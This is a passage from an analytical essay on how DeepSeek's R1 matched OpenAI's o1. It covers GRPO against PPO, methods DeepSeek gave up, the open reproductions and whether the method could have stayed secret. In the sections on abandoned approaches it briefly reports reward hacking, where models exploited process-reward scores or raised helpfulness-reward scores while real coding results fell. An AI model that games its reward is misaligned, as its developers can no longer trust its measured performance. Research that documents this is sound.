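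| ArenaHard (open-ended requests, with a GPT-4 model as judge) | 53.6 | 92.3 |

R1 is much better than R1-Zero at programming and at almost everything a user would notice. The two are nearly level on the AIME, and R1-Zero is ahead on the Chinese olympiad and on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Its GPQA Diamond score is practically the same as that of OpenAI's December version of o1. So DeepSeek had already reached o1's level in mathematics and science with a base model, checkable questions and one long run of reinforcement learning. The four stages that followed mostly turned that ability into a product, and they seem to have slightly reduced it.

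### GRPO against the older algorithm

GRPO is a simplified form of proximal policy optimization (PPO), which dates from 2017 and was already widely used to train language models. The two differ mainly in how they calculate the advantage. PPO uses a second neural network, the value model, to predict the final reward from a partial answer. The advantage is then roughly how much better the outcome was than predicted. GRPO has no value model, which saves a great deal of memory and computation because the value model is usually about as large as the model being trained. That saving alone is a strong reason to use GRPO for a model with 671 billion weights.

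DeepSeek adds that long reasoning makes the value model's task harder, because a model that is likely to reverse itself later gives few clues in its first thousand tokens about whether it will succeed. DeepSeek also argues that the usual form of PPO unintentionally discourages long answers. PPO subtracts a small penalty for drift from the reward at every token, and these penalties add up over thousands of tokens. GRPO accounts for drift separately from the reward.

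To compare PPO and GRPO, DeepSeek trained a 16-billion-weight coding model with each and measured its accuracy on MATH. PPO did considerably worse at first because of a single setting, λ, which controls how much PPO relies on the value model's predictions rather than the final reward. Most public PPO software sets λ to 0.95. At that value, the final reward has a direct weight of 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6%, for a token 100 places before the end of an answer, and the rest of the signal depends on the value model. When DeepSeek set λ to 1, so that the final reward counted in full for every token, PPO did nearly as well as GRPO.

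On this evidence, GRPO needs fewer computing resources than PPO and is easier to use, but it does not produce a much better model. The test covers one small model and one set of problems, so it can't show whether PPO would have matched GRPO on V3-Base. It suggests that a developer who knew only PPO, published in 2017, could have got a similar result with careful tuning and enough memory.

### What DeepSeek tried and gave up

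Both versions of the paper describe two approaches that DeepSeek abandoned. DeepSeek cautions that its failures do not prove that either approach is unable to produce a good reasoning model.

DeepSeek also tried training with a process reward model, a neural network that scores each step of a solution, but ran into several problems. Steps in general reasoning were hard to define, and it was hard to judge whether a given step was right. Automatic labels were not good enough, and human labels were too slow to produce in bulk. The model in training also learned to exploit the scores. In earlier work at DeepSeek, by contrast, Shao and colleagues had found that scoring each step worked better than scoring only the result, in tests on a model with 1.3 billion weights. DeepSeek still found process reward models useful for ranking finished answers, which is similar to how OpenAI said it had used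 a learned scoring function on the AIME.

The other was Monte Carlo tree search, the technique behind AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players. DeepSeek had its model divide each answer into marked steps, then explored many continuations from each step, using a value model to pick out the promising ones. DeepSeek trained both models on the solutions this search found, then repeated the cycle. The same loop kept improving AlphaGo's play, but it failed for language because there are vastly more possible continuations than in a board game. When DeepSeek capped the number of branches, the search got stuck on mediocre solutions. The value model was also hard to train, and a poor one misdirected every later step. Search did improve answers when DeepSeek used a value model it had trained beforehand, but the model did not keep improving by learning from its own searches.

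DeepSeek also saw reward hacking. When it trained a model against its helpfulness reward model, the reward scores kept rising while the trained model's results on Codeforces problems fell. DeepSeek found that fixed rules held up well as a check, as did using a language model to compare a short answer with the known one. Neither works for long or open-ended writing, which is why DeepSeek still needed supervised examples for R1.

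The later version adds that DeepSeek first tried reinforcement learning on models with 7 billion and 16 billion weights, and neither improved meaningfully on the AIME. As their answers got longer, they became repetitive. The method started to work when DeepSeek moved to models with 32 billion, 230 billion and finally 671 billion weights. Size is not the whole explanation, since DeepSeek also reports that reinforcement learning took a 7-billion-weight Qwen model specialised in mathematics to 22.3% on the AIME, against 7.9% for the version that Alibaba had trained to follow instructions.

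Even with 32 billion weights, a general-purpose Qwen model trained with reinforcement learning fell far short of R1-Zero. After more than 10,000 steps, it scored 47.0% on the AIME, about the same as Alibaba's own QwQ-32B-Preview. DeepSeek then trained the same Qwen base model on the 800,000 examples it had prepared for R1, without reinforcement learning, and that version scored 72.6%.

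## The view that the method was too simple to stay secret

Perhaps a method as simple as the one behind R1-Zero cannot stay secret. Researchers had published all of its parts before September 2024, and many groups had the skill to combine them. On this view, one of those groups would soon have done so even if OpenAI had never announced o1.

That last claim is the hardest to establish. It also separates this explanation from the idea that the announcement itself gave the method away.

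### The parts that were already public

In January 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google introduced chain-of-thought prompting. They put a few worked examples, with every step written out, before a question, and the language model then wrote out its own steps. This raised the score of Google's largest model on a set of grade-school word problems from 18% to 57%. The researchers had not changed the model's weights, so it could already reason in steps, and the prompt only got it to do so.

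Two months later, Eric Zelikman and colleagues at Stanford and Google turned the idea into a training method, STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner). The model writes out its working for each training question, and a program keeps the working if the final answer is right. When the answer is wrong, the researchers show the model the right answer and have it write working that leads to it. They train the model on everything they kept, then repeat the process with the improved model.

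STaR is close to reinforcement learning with a rule-based reward. The main difference is that STaR discards wrong attempts, whereas GRPO makes them less likely. Shao and colleagues later compared methods of both kinds on a model with 1.3 billion weights. Training on correct solutions the model wrote at the outset initially worked about as well as training on new ones it wrote as it improved, but later fell well behind. GRPO beat both, but it also used a neural reward model in these runs, so the penalty for wrong attempts was not the only change.

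The method of rewarding models for checkable answers was also public. Researchers at Salesforce had used software tests to reward programming models in 2022. In January 2024, a ByteDance group published ReFT, which gave a language model a short warm-up on worked solutions and then trained it with PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm. The reward depended on whether the model's final answer matched the known answer. This was most of the R1-Zero method, eight months before o1. The group tested it on small models and fairly easy word problems, and got a useful improvement but nothing like o1. A month later, Shao and colleagues published GRPO, which let such training use less computing power.

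The dates therefore give this view solid support. But the literature also contained many other methods, and OpenAI's own papers pointed away from the ones that worked for DeepSeek. In 2021 OpenAI trained a second network to pick the best of many solutions to a word problem. In May 2023 it reported that scoring each step worked better than scoring only the result, and it released 800,000 human labels for individual steps. Shao and colleagues noted that roughly 20% of these labels were wrong. An outsider who followed OpenAI's papers closely would probably have built a process reward model, which scores each step. DeepSeek tried this for R1 and gave it up.

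Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a version of this argument based on open research a few days after R1 came out. In a post quoted in Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Says AI Industry Disruptor DeepSeek May Have Copied Its Work*, he wrote that DeepSeek "came up with new ideas and built them on top of other people's work". LeCun had long argued for open models and Meta published its own, so he had an interest in this view. The dates support him on the building blocks, but they don't show how hard it was to choose among them.

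### What OpenAI's head of research conceded

The best testimony for this view comes from OpenAI. On 28 January 2025, eight days after R1's release, Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, congratulated DeepSeek on X for producing an "o1-level reasoning model". He wrote that DeepSeek's paper showed it had "independently found some of the core ideas" that OpenAI had found on its way to o1.

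Unlike almost every other commentator, Chen knew how OpenAI had trained o1. He also had little reason to flatter a competitor, and his word "independently" was hard to square with OpenAI's complaint that same week that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. He did not concede everything, and in the same thread he called the outside reaction overblown, especially on cost.

Chen's statement is narrower than it can sound. He referred only to "some" of the core ideas and did not list them, so they could be as general as reinforcement learning on checkable problems with long chains of thought, or as specific as a rule-based reward with no scoring of steps. He was also judging from DeepSeek's paper, from which he could learn what DeepSeek had done but not why it had tried it. "Independently" rules out copying the algorithm, but the announcement of o1 could still have helped DeepSeek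 by showing that such a method existed.

### What happened once R1 was public

A secret that several developers hold lasts only as long as all of them keep it. Suppose five developers know a method, and each has a one-in-five chance of publishing it in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody publishes is 0.8 to the power of 5, or about 33%, and over two years it is about 11%. Real developers watch one another, so these figures are only an illustration, but the method becomes public as soon as the developer most willing to publish does so. OpenAI could still keep its own method private after DeepSeek published the R1 paper on 20 January 2025, but this protected little except whatever OpenAI knew beyond that paper.

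DeepSeek withheld R1's training data and many of its settings, according to *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce the model. Within days of the release, Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, started a project called Open-R1 to rebuild the missing pieces in public. Lewis Tunstall, a researcher there, told Fortune (2025) in early February that he hoped "collectively we can decipher the secrets of R1".

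The first results came in the same week as R1. In TinyZero, a group at the University of California, Berkeley trained a model with 3 billion weights on number puzzles, and the model learned to check and correct its own attempts. *How Difficulty-Aware Staged Reinforcement Learning Enhances LLMs' Reasoning Capabilities* (Ji, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) puts TinyZero's computing cost at under $30 and describes a version of GRPO from Fudan University with about 300 lines of core code.

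SimpleRL, from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, followed TinyZero within a day or so and used only 8,000 mathematics problems. Logic-RL, in February, used 5,000 logic puzzles and reported that the model also got better at contest mathematics, which was not part of this training. The table compares these and three later projects with R1-Zero. Starting models, algorithms and numbers of questions for the reproductions come from Zhang and colleagues' survey, and the AIME scores come from the projects themselves.

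| Project | Published (2025) | Starting model | Questions | Algorithm | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyZero | January | Qwen2.5, 3 billion weights | not listed | PPO | not tested |
| SimpleRL-Zero | January | Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion | 8,000 | PPO | 33.3% |
| Logic-RL | February | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 5,000 | REINFORCE++ | not comparable |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero (StepFun) | March | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 129,000 | PPO | 48.1% |
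| DAPO (ByteDance) | March | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 17,000 | DAPO | 50.0% |
| Oat-Zero | March | Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion | not listed | Dr. GRPO | 43.3% |
| R1-Zero (DeepSeek) | January | DeepSeek-V3-Base, 671 billion | 88,000 | GRPO | 77.9% |

These results support the view in one respect, because the choice of algorithm hardly mattered and GRPO therefore cannot have been the valuable secret. StepFun, a Chinese AI company, used ordinary PPO with λ set to 1, the setting that DeepSeek had found to work, and matched the 47.0% that DeepSeek got with GRPO on the same 32-billion-weight Qwen model. ByteDance scored slightly higher with a modified GRPO and about half as many training steps.

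DAPO also shows how quickly a method improves once people can work on it openly. In the formula of Shao and colleagues, each attempt counts equally whatever its length, so a token in a 100-token attempt has nine times the weight of a token in a 900-token attempt. DAPO weights all tokens equally, so long chains of thought influence training in proportion to their length. It also sets separate limits on how far training may raise and lower the probability of a token. By October 2025, *Reasoning Curriculum* had adopted ByteDance's version instead of the original, along with the SimpleRL group's advice to reward only correct answers and not their format. In November the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, released Olmo 3, which includes reasoning models with 7 billion and 32 billion weights, and published the training data and code, the kind of detail that DeepSeek had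 left out.

All this happened after publication, though, so it is weaker evidence than it appears that the method would have come out anyway. Many discoveries that were hard to make are easy to repeat. The Berkeley students who spent $30 already knew what result to expect, that simply checking the answer was enough, and roughly how long to let the model write.

### How far the reproductions got

The reproductions by reinforcement learning alone fell well short of o1. The best in the table solved half of the AIME problems, while the September version of o1 solved 74.4% on the first attempt. A model with 32 billion weights is far smaller than V3-Base, and probably smaller than the model behind o1, so the comparison isn't a fair test of the method. Still, nobody showed in the first months after R1 that the published recipe was enough to reach o1's scores without a very large base model.

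Projects that distilled R1's reasoning traces did much better, though they did not reproduce DeepSeek's method. Zhang and colleagues list the results on the 2024 AIME and, where reported, the 2025 AIME.

| Project | Starting model | Examples | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-R1 | Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion | 220,000 | 36.7% | 40.0% |
| S1k-1.1 | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 1,000 | 56.7% | 50.0% |
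| LIMO | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 817 | 57.1% | 44.5% |
| OpenThoughts | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 114,000 | 68.0% | 49.3% |
| Light-R1 | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | about 76,000, then 3,600 | 73.0% | 64.3% |

Light-R1 comes close to o1's September score on the 2024 test. But four of the five projects score 7 to 19 points lower on the 2025 contest, which was held that February, months after Alibaba released the Qwen2.5 models. The later contest may have been harder. The projects may also have trained on some of the older questions. According to Zhang and colleagues, only Light-R1 and LIMO explicitly report removing test questions from their data, and the Light-R1 team found that several widely used open datasets contained parts of the MATH-500 test.

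Open-R1 aimed to reproduce DeepSeek's entire procedure in three steps: distillation from R1, then an R1-Zero-style run, then the full sequence. Its early distilled model scored 36.7% on the 2024 AIME, while DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size, trained on 800,000 examples, scored 55.5%. The starting models and the mix of data differed, so we can't say which accounts for the gap, but DeepSeek evidently still had some know-how that Open-R1 lacked.

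DeepScaleR, a model with only 1.5 billion weights, drew attention for scoring 43.1% on the AIME after reinforcement learning on 40,000 problems. Ji and colleagues describe it as surpassing o1-preview, but it beat only the lower of the two scores that OpenAI gave for that model. More importantly, DeepScaleR started from a small Qwen model that DeepSeek had already trained on R1's outputs. Ji and colleagues started from the same model and raised its score by 13.4 points to 42.3%, so about two thirds of their final score came from the starting model.

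### The seven months after GRPO

If the method was so simple, it is odd that nobody published a result like o1's in the seven months between the GRPO paper and OpenAI's announcement. It is especially odd that DeepSeek didn't, because its researchers wrote the GRPO paper and had nearly everything they would need for R1-Zero.

Shao and colleagues trained on about 144,000 questions, more than were used for R1-Zero, and took 64 attempts at each question, four times as many as in R1-Zero's training. In the same paper, they classified training methods by type of reward and listed a rule-based check of the final answer under the simpler methods that train only on correct solutions. They paired GRPO, the better algorithm, with a neural reward model, which they thought would give it finer distinctions to work with. They did not report combining GRPO with the rule-based check.

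Their plans for further work show what they thought was missing: tree search to explore solutions, reward models that generalise better and express uncertainty, and a cheap way to build good process reward models. Neither tree search nor process reward models worked for R1. The changes that did help were a larger base model, longer attempts and an exact check. None of these had to be invented, but a researcher in February 2024 had no particular reason to prefer them, and the first two made the experiment far more expensive.

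Seven months is also not long to wait for a rediscovery, and companies don't publish all their work. OpenAI was certainly training such models then, and other companies may have been. The public record doesn't rule out that DeepSeek or Google would have found the method by mid-2025 without the announcement. But the groups that set out to copy o1 in autumn 2024 often turned to search and step-by-step scoring too, which would be strange if the right combination had been obvious.

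Another, more practical reason for the delay was the lack of a suitable open model to start from. Nearly all the reproductions depend on Qwen2.5, which Alibaba released on 19 September 2024, a week after o1. Of the 15 reinforcement learning projects that Zhang and colleagues compare, ten start directly from a Qwen2.5 model, and at least three more start from Qwen models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs. Only Xiaomi's MiMo clearly began from its developer's own base model. In the spring of 2024, a university group had no open model of Qwen2.5's quality and size to try the method on, and DeepSeek's own attempts with smaller models made no real progress on the AIME.

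### What the training adds to the base model

The dependence on Qwen raises the possibility that reinforcement learning mostly draws out abilities the model gained in pretraining. Shao and colleagues' figures already suggested this. The coding model they started with scored 12.5% on MATH. Further pretraining, more than half of it on mathematical web pages, raised its score to 36.2%, above that of a Google model with 77 times as many weights. Training on worked solutions and then with GRPO raised it to 51.7%, and GRPO supplied only about an eighth of the total gain.

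In April 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University tested the idea in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They gave base models and their reinforcement-trained versions many attempts at each problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts.

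Suppose, for example, that a base model has a 2% chance of solving each of two problems on any attempt. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. With one attempt at each, the base model solves 0.04 problems on average and the trained model solves 0.9. With 100 attempts at each, the base model has a 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%, chance of solving each problem at least once, so it solves 1.73 on average, while the trained model solves one. Training has made the model far more useful but has narrowed the range of problems it can solve.

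The comparison at 100 attempts matters little to customers who don't know the answer, because they can't tell which attempt is right. A model that gets it right the first time is worth much more to them, and that is what OpenAI was selling. Still, if Yue and colleagues are right, the base models of the time already had most of the reasoning ability that made o1 impressive, and OpenAI's secret was a way of drawing it out.

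In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Rulin Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math, a model with 7 billion weights, using GRPO and rewards assigned at random, regardless of whether an answer was right. Its score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were correct. Random rewards should not, on average, push a model in any particular direction. The researchers traced the gain to GRPO's clipping step, which tends to favour whatever the model already writes with high probability when the rewards carry no information. One of this model's habits was to work through problems in program code, and its answers were more often right when it did. The share of its answers that used code rose from 65% before training to more than 90% after. Other model families, such as Llama and OLMo, gained little or nothing from random rewards.

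The result makes Qwen-based reproductions harder to interpret. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu et al., 2025) later offered memorization as an explanation. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 question, Qwen2.5 completed the rest word for word more than half the time, which suggests that the test was in its pretraining data. On newly made problems, correct rewards helped but random ones did not. So reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers does teach something, but a Qwen model's good score on an old test is weak evidence of how much.

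There is also contrary evidence. *ProRL*, a May 2025 paper from NVIDIA, reported that a much longer training run on a wider range of tasks let a 1.5-billion-weight model solve problems that its starting model failed even after many attempts. The gains were largest on tasks where the starting model had been worst. Yue and colleagues mostly studied shorter runs, and nobody has published the same test on V3-Base. In a December 2025 review quoted by Willison, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, wrote that models trained on checkable rewards "spontaneously develop strategies that look like" reasoning. It is still unsettled whether the training creates these strategies or only makes them more frequent.

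Both sides agree that the starting model has to be good enough. Ji and colleagues sorted training problems by difficulty and found that their model learned most from a set where it started with an average reward of 0.58, and least efficiently from one where it started at 0.17. LIMO's 817 examples also support this, since so few could hardly have taught a model mathematics it did not already know.

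This made the method a poor secret for OpenAI to rely on. It was simple enough for another developer to describe in one paper, and its effect depended on base models that several companies were already building for other reasons. As those models improved, rediscovering the method took less luck and fewer refinements.

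## The view that OpenAI's release gave the method away

Before September 2024, other developers may have lacked only the knowledge that training a model to reason at length would work. On this view, OpenAI's secret lost much of its value when the company released o1-preview, even though it never published the algorithm, the reward or the data.

### The case as its holders put it

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "It is (relatively) easy to copy something that you know works", but extremely hard to do something new and risky without knowing whether it will succeed. International Intrigue quoted the remark in *Did China just dethrone OpenAI?*, a newsletter article about R1. Altman had posted it in late December 2024, just after DeepSeek released V3 and more than three weeks before R1, so he was stating a general rule about followers and can't have been explaining R1. International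 Intrigue applied the rule to o1, arguing that a company can try to keep the "how" secret, but once it announces the "what", its advantage may last only days. That is an exaggeration, since even DeepSeek's preview took 69 days.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gave a more detailed version in 2025. He had heard from a source he thought credible that when OpenAI released o1, its employees believed other leading companies had already worked out something similar. By his account, those companies were well behind, so the release helped them much more than OpenAI had expected. When asked what competitors could have learned from the release beyond the rumours, Greenblatt answered that the clues in it helped a good deal, mostly because people could use the model and less because of OpenAI's blog post. He added that competitors had not been very motivated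 to copy the work earlier because they didn't know how important it was or how good the results were. The story about OpenAI's employees rests on one unnamed source, but Greenblatt's points about access to the model and competitors' motivation don't depend on it.

Invented numbers can illustrate the point about motivation. Suppose a research project costs $10 million and is worth $30 million if it succeeds. A company that puts the chance of success at 20% expects to lose $4 million on average, so it spends its money elsewhere. If it then sees a competitor succeed and raises its estimate to 60%, it expects to gain $8 million. It starts the project, although it has learned nothing about how to carry it out.

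OpenAI's researchers did not have this certainty at the start. Ilge Akkaya told Sequoia Capital that in five and a half years at the company she had been wrong several times about the path to artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can), and that she had first expected it to come through robotics. A colleague said in the same interview that he became convinced when the data started to make sense and the trends lined up. OpenAI had to run experiments to reach that conviction, while its competitors got much of it from two published plots and a model they could try.

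Jesse Hoogland, who directs the AI safety research group Timaeus, argued in December 2024 that OpenAI had "leaked enough bits to tightly constrain the space of possibilities" for how o1 worked. He thought there were only a few ingredients (the chain of thought, some way of checking solutions and a learning algorithm) and only so many ways to combine them. He predicted that open developers would catch up, and thought that DeepSeek's preview and Alibaba's QwQ might mean they already had.

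### The argument for guarding algorithmic secrets

A developer whose lead depends on knowing something that others don't has reason to protect that knowledge much more carefully. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this argument in *Situational Awareness*, an essay series published in June 2024, three months before o1. He estimated that better algorithms made training about three times as efficient each year, roughly as much as developers gained by using more computing power. He argued that if American laboratories kept a few years of these improvements from Chinese competitors, the advantage would be like having a computing cluster ten or a hundred times larger.

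Aschenbrenner was most worried about protecting new methods. Developers were running out of web text for pretraining, and he thought they were then developing the methods that would come next, including reinforcement learning. He considered the laboratories' security far too weak to keep these ideas from a determined state, and wanted it raised to the standard of secret defence work.

At Aschenbrenner's rate of progress, a 130-day lead is equivalent to a modest 1.5-fold increase in compute (10 to the power of 0.5 × 130/365). But that rate describes a steady accumulation of small improvements, and o1 was a larger step. It's hard to believe that GPT-4o would have come anywhere near o1's AIME score if OpenAI had trained it with 1.5 times as much compute.

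The o1 episode supports Aschenbrenner's view of how valuable such a secret is, but his remedy would not have helped OpenAI much. Vetting staff and isolating computers protect against spies and careless employees. On Greenblatt's account, competitors caught up because OpenAI sold the product, and it could not have earned money from o1 while hiding that it worked. Tight security would have protected the method only until OpenAI released the model.

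### What outsiders could work out from the release

*Reverse engineering OpenAI's o1*, an article in the Interconnects newsletter, calls the published information substantial and adds that OpenAI had let prominent outsiders test the model early. But some details were missing. ARC Prize, a non-profit that runs a reasoning benchmark, pointed out that OpenAI had fixed the amount of compute the model used on each answer and hidden the setting from developers, so outsiders could not vary it to see how it affected accuracy.

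Hoogland, drawing on a talk by the computer scientists Sasha Rush and Daniel Ritter, started from OpenAI's sentence describing its training as data-efficient reinforcement learning on the chain of thought. He inferred that o1 answers by writing a single chain of thought, without running a separate search program. He also inferred that o1 had learned from its own attempts, and that the training needed few human-labelled examples, though it might still need a lot of compute.

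Noam Brown gave another clue when he said that o1 began to develop abilities such as correcting itself while the team was still discussing how to teach them. Hoogland therefore ruled out any method that deliberately programmed them in. One reader warned him against relying on isolated sentences from an announcement written for marketing. Another replied that the published traces, in which "Wait" and "Alternatively" appear often, showed the behaviour was real.

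That left Hoogland with four possible explanations, taken from Rush and Ritter, of how OpenAI had trained o1. The following month, DeepSeek published an account of R1-Zero that can be compared with these explanations.

| Candidate | How the training would work | Hoogland's view in December 2024 | What DeepSeek did for R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and check | The model makes many attempts and trains on the ones that pass a check | Simple and well studied, but probably too wasteful of compute | Checked finished answers, and also trained the model away from wrong ones |
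| Process rewards | A second network scores each step, and training uses these scores | More complex; Rush's favourite | Tried this and gave it up |
| Guided search | Scores steer a search through partial solutions, and the model learns from what the search finds | The most exciting, but very complex and with little success in open research | Tried this and gave it up |
| Learning to correct | Developers splice wrong attempts and a right one into a single text with mistakes and corrections | Unlikely, given Brown's remark | Did not use it; corrections became common during training |

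R1-Zero most resembles the candidate that both men had thought less likely. When R1 came out, Rush concluded in a post-mortem that the simplest of the four candidates had been enough. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the post-mortem in *On DeepSeek's r1*, thanked DeepSeek for explaining its failures with process reward models and tree search, and wished more developers would do the same.

Hoogland also guessed that the check was "probably some kind of learned reward model", though he allowed that it might be automatic, as with software tests. A reader disagreed, arguing that most of the checking was probably automatic because OpenAI's figures showed o1 far ahead in mathematics, code and standardised tests, where the right answer is known, but no better at creative writing. The reader also mentioned that Nathan Lambert, who leads the later stages of training at the Allen Institute for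 AI, had rewarded models for verifiably correct answers and seen them begin to write things like "wait, let me check my work".

That is very close to the R1-Zero recipe, and the reader had worked it out from results OpenAI published on the first day. It is the best example of a published clue pointing to the method. But the same figures had been public since September, and most people who tried to reconstruct o1 drew other conclusions from them.

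### Attempts to rebuild o1

GAIR, the Shanghai Jiao Tong University group, measured OpenAI's sample traces as part of an attempt to rebuild o1 in public. *O1 Replication Journey* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes the work from 12 September to 8 October. The group wanted to record what it tried, including the failures, so that others would not have to repeat it. It did not aim to match o1's scores, which it considered out of reach with the information and resources it had.

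Qin and colleagues had two doctoral students in mathematics map the structure of o1's reasoning. They noticed that the model turned back when a line of reasoning failed. To the team, this looked like a search through a branching tree, where the problem is the root, each node is a reasoning step, and the searcher retreats from dead ends. This kind of search requires knowing which steps are wrong, so they concluded that they needed a reward model that scores each step. The plan was sensible given the traces, but it relied on tree search and step-by-step scoring, both of which DeepSeek abandoned.

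They then tried other ways of producing long reasoning. In one, the model chose at each point whether to continue, go back, reflect or stop. In another, one model reasoned while a second criticised it and told it when to go back. They also had people write down their complete thinking, including wrong turns.

Their main experiment trained models on 327 examples that kept the wrong turns and the corrections. They called this "journey learning" and compared it with "shortcut learning", where the model sees only the direct route to the answer. Journey learning scored higher than shortcut learning on MATH-500 by 8.4 and 8.0 percentage points for two versions of DeepSeek's 7-billion-weight mathematics model.

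One of their sample solutions shows that the model had learned to go back when something was plainly wrong. The problem gives the product of 3t² + 5t + a and 4t² + bt − 2 as 12t⁴ + 26t³ − 8t² − 16t + 6, and asks for a + b. The model correctly finds that b is 2, but makes a mistake in the next line and gets −3.5 for a, which should be −3. It then treats −16 as equal to −10 − 7. When the last term gives 6 = 7, it writes "Wait a second", works out a again from that term and reaches the correct answer, −1, without ever finding the original mistake.

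Gaining eight points from 327 examples is impressive, but the method teaches self-correction by demonstration, which Brown had said OpenAI did not need to do. GAIR's model was also the same size as one that made no real progress on the AIME when DeepSeek trained it with reinforcement learning. By late November the group had turned to the simpler approach of training a model on o1's answers.

A second reconstruction came from Fudan University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory in December. Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling of Search and Learning*, set out a roadmap with four parts:

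- Policy initialization: give the model a good start through pretraining, and teach it human-like habits of reasoning by example or by prompt.
- Reward design: turn a single reward for the final answer into many rewards along the way, and train reward models for tasks that have no checkable answer.
- Search: use the rewards to look for better solutions than the model would write unaided, both in training and when it answers users.
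- Learning: train the model on what the search finds, and repeat.

They modelled their approach on AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned Go without human games by alternating search and learning. They chose search to implement o1's thinking because it keeps improving as developers add compute, an argument they borrowed from the computer scientist Richard Sutton. They also recognised that search at answering time can make results worse, because the networks that guide it have to evaluate text unlike the text they were trained on.

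Zeng and colleagues correctly saw reinforcement learning as central and doubted that copying o1's outputs would produce a better model than o1. They also identified six reasoning behaviours, including self-evaluation and self-correction, in the traces OpenAI had published, and proposed instilling them before reinforcement learning began. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without most of this, and the roadmap was only weeks old when R1 came out.

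Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) reported another guess by observers, that OpenAI had trained o1 on step-by-step reasoning produced by people, in line with its 2023 paper on scoring each step. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without such examples, though it used a few thousand for R1.

R1 doesn't establish how OpenAI trained o1, because OpenAI may have used techniques that were unnecessary. But attempts to reconstruct the method do show how much the release revealed. By December most careful readers had the general idea, reinforcement learning on long chains of thought. Many then added search or step-by-step scoring, which made the project harder and, as DeepSeek found, didn't help. Search seemed plausible from the traces because a model that backtracks looks as if it is searching. A group that relied closely on the released evidence could easily have spent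 the autumn on the wrong experiments.

### What Moonshot and DeepSeek took from o1

The companies that matched o1 have said little about how it influenced them. The most direct account comes from Flood Sung, a researcher at Moonshot AI, who wrote about the development of Kimi k1.5 soon after its release in January 2025. More than a year earlier, a Moonshot co-founder had found that a very small model could do arithmetic on long numbers if it learned to write out every step. Moonshot knew from this that long chains of thought worked, but gave them low priority because long outputs were slow and expensive to generate. The company reconsidered because of o1.

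Sung's account fits Greenblatt's point about motivation almost exactly. Moonshot already had the idea and some evidence for it, and OpenAI gave it a reason to spend the money. The account is one researcher's recollection, but he had little to gain from admitting that his company had passed over the idea that made o1 famous.

Yang Zhilin, Moonshot's founder, sounded confident about the approach in a late-2024 interview with KrASIA, a business news site. He said that labelling as few as a hundred pieces of data could have a big effect, that the model would do the rest, and that the main remaining difficulty was tuning it. Moonshot then built k1.5 without tree search, process reward models or a value model. Its researchers noted that earlier published work had not produced competitive results. Moonshot and DeepSeek reached much the same simple recipe and published it on the same day, while public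 discussion still favoured more complicated ones.

DeepSeek has been less forthcoming about o1's influence. In the first version of its R1 paper, it credited OpenAI with being the first to improve a model's answers by lengthening its chain of thought, and said that earlier research on process rewards, reinforcement learning and search had not reached o1's level. DeepSeek was therefore trying to match o1, but it did not explain which clues it had used, if any. It had already published GRPO, so it had less to learn from the announcement than most labs. This fits Mark Chen's remark that DeepSeek had found some of the core ideas independently.

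### The rumours, and rivals with the same clues

Rumours about OpenAI's work on reasoning circulated for ten months before o1's release, but no company visibly copied it in that time. Greenblatt concluded that secrecy had worked surprisingly well. In *Here's something that confuses me about o1/o3*, a forum user called the idea obvious and asked why neither OpenAI nor any competitor had trained such a model at scale in 2022 or 2023.

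A few hints about the method were probably not enough for competitors to copy it, because rumours were already circulating in 2023 and copying didn't start then. Competitors moved only when they could see o1's results and try the model, as you would expect if proof mattered more than hints. But base models also improved in late 2024, with Qwen2.5 and then DeepSeek-V3, so the dates alone can't show whether better base models or proof that the idea worked set off the wave of reasoning models.

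It is harder to explain the behaviour of richer companies this way. Google, Anthropic and Meta read the same announcement as DeepSeek and could use the same model. Google and Anthropic still took months to release reasoning models, and Meta's Llama 4, released in April 2025, did not include one. At the time of DeepSeek's first releases, some people guessed that Google and Anthropic were still working through safety questions, or that Anthropic had a reasoning model in-house and was using its outputs to train Claude. The delays may also simply reflect different priorities.

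The delays show that the clues were not enough by themselves. A developer who knows that a competitor has made an idea work still has to find out how many attempts the model should make at each question, how long to let it write, and how to stop training from going wrong. Hoogland skipped these practical problems in his reconstruction and acknowledged that they were "where the difficulty lies".

Greenblatt's two reasons therefore don't have equal support. There is good evidence, including Moonshot's own account, that the release motivated competitors, but only weak evidence that it taught them the method. The release mainly offered a correct general direction that several groups, including DeepSeek, were already following, and a clue about checkable answers that most readers missed.

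### What laboratories disclosed afterwards

Laboratories kept announcing their successes after R1 but became more careful with reasoning traces. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, it said it had used about ten times as much training compute as for o1 and that performance was still improving. This was the same kind of information as the two plots of September 2024, again without an algorithm or a description of the data. In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for secondary-school students. It credited advances in general-purpose reinforcement learning and in the use of compute at answering time. It published the model's proofs but not the model or the method.

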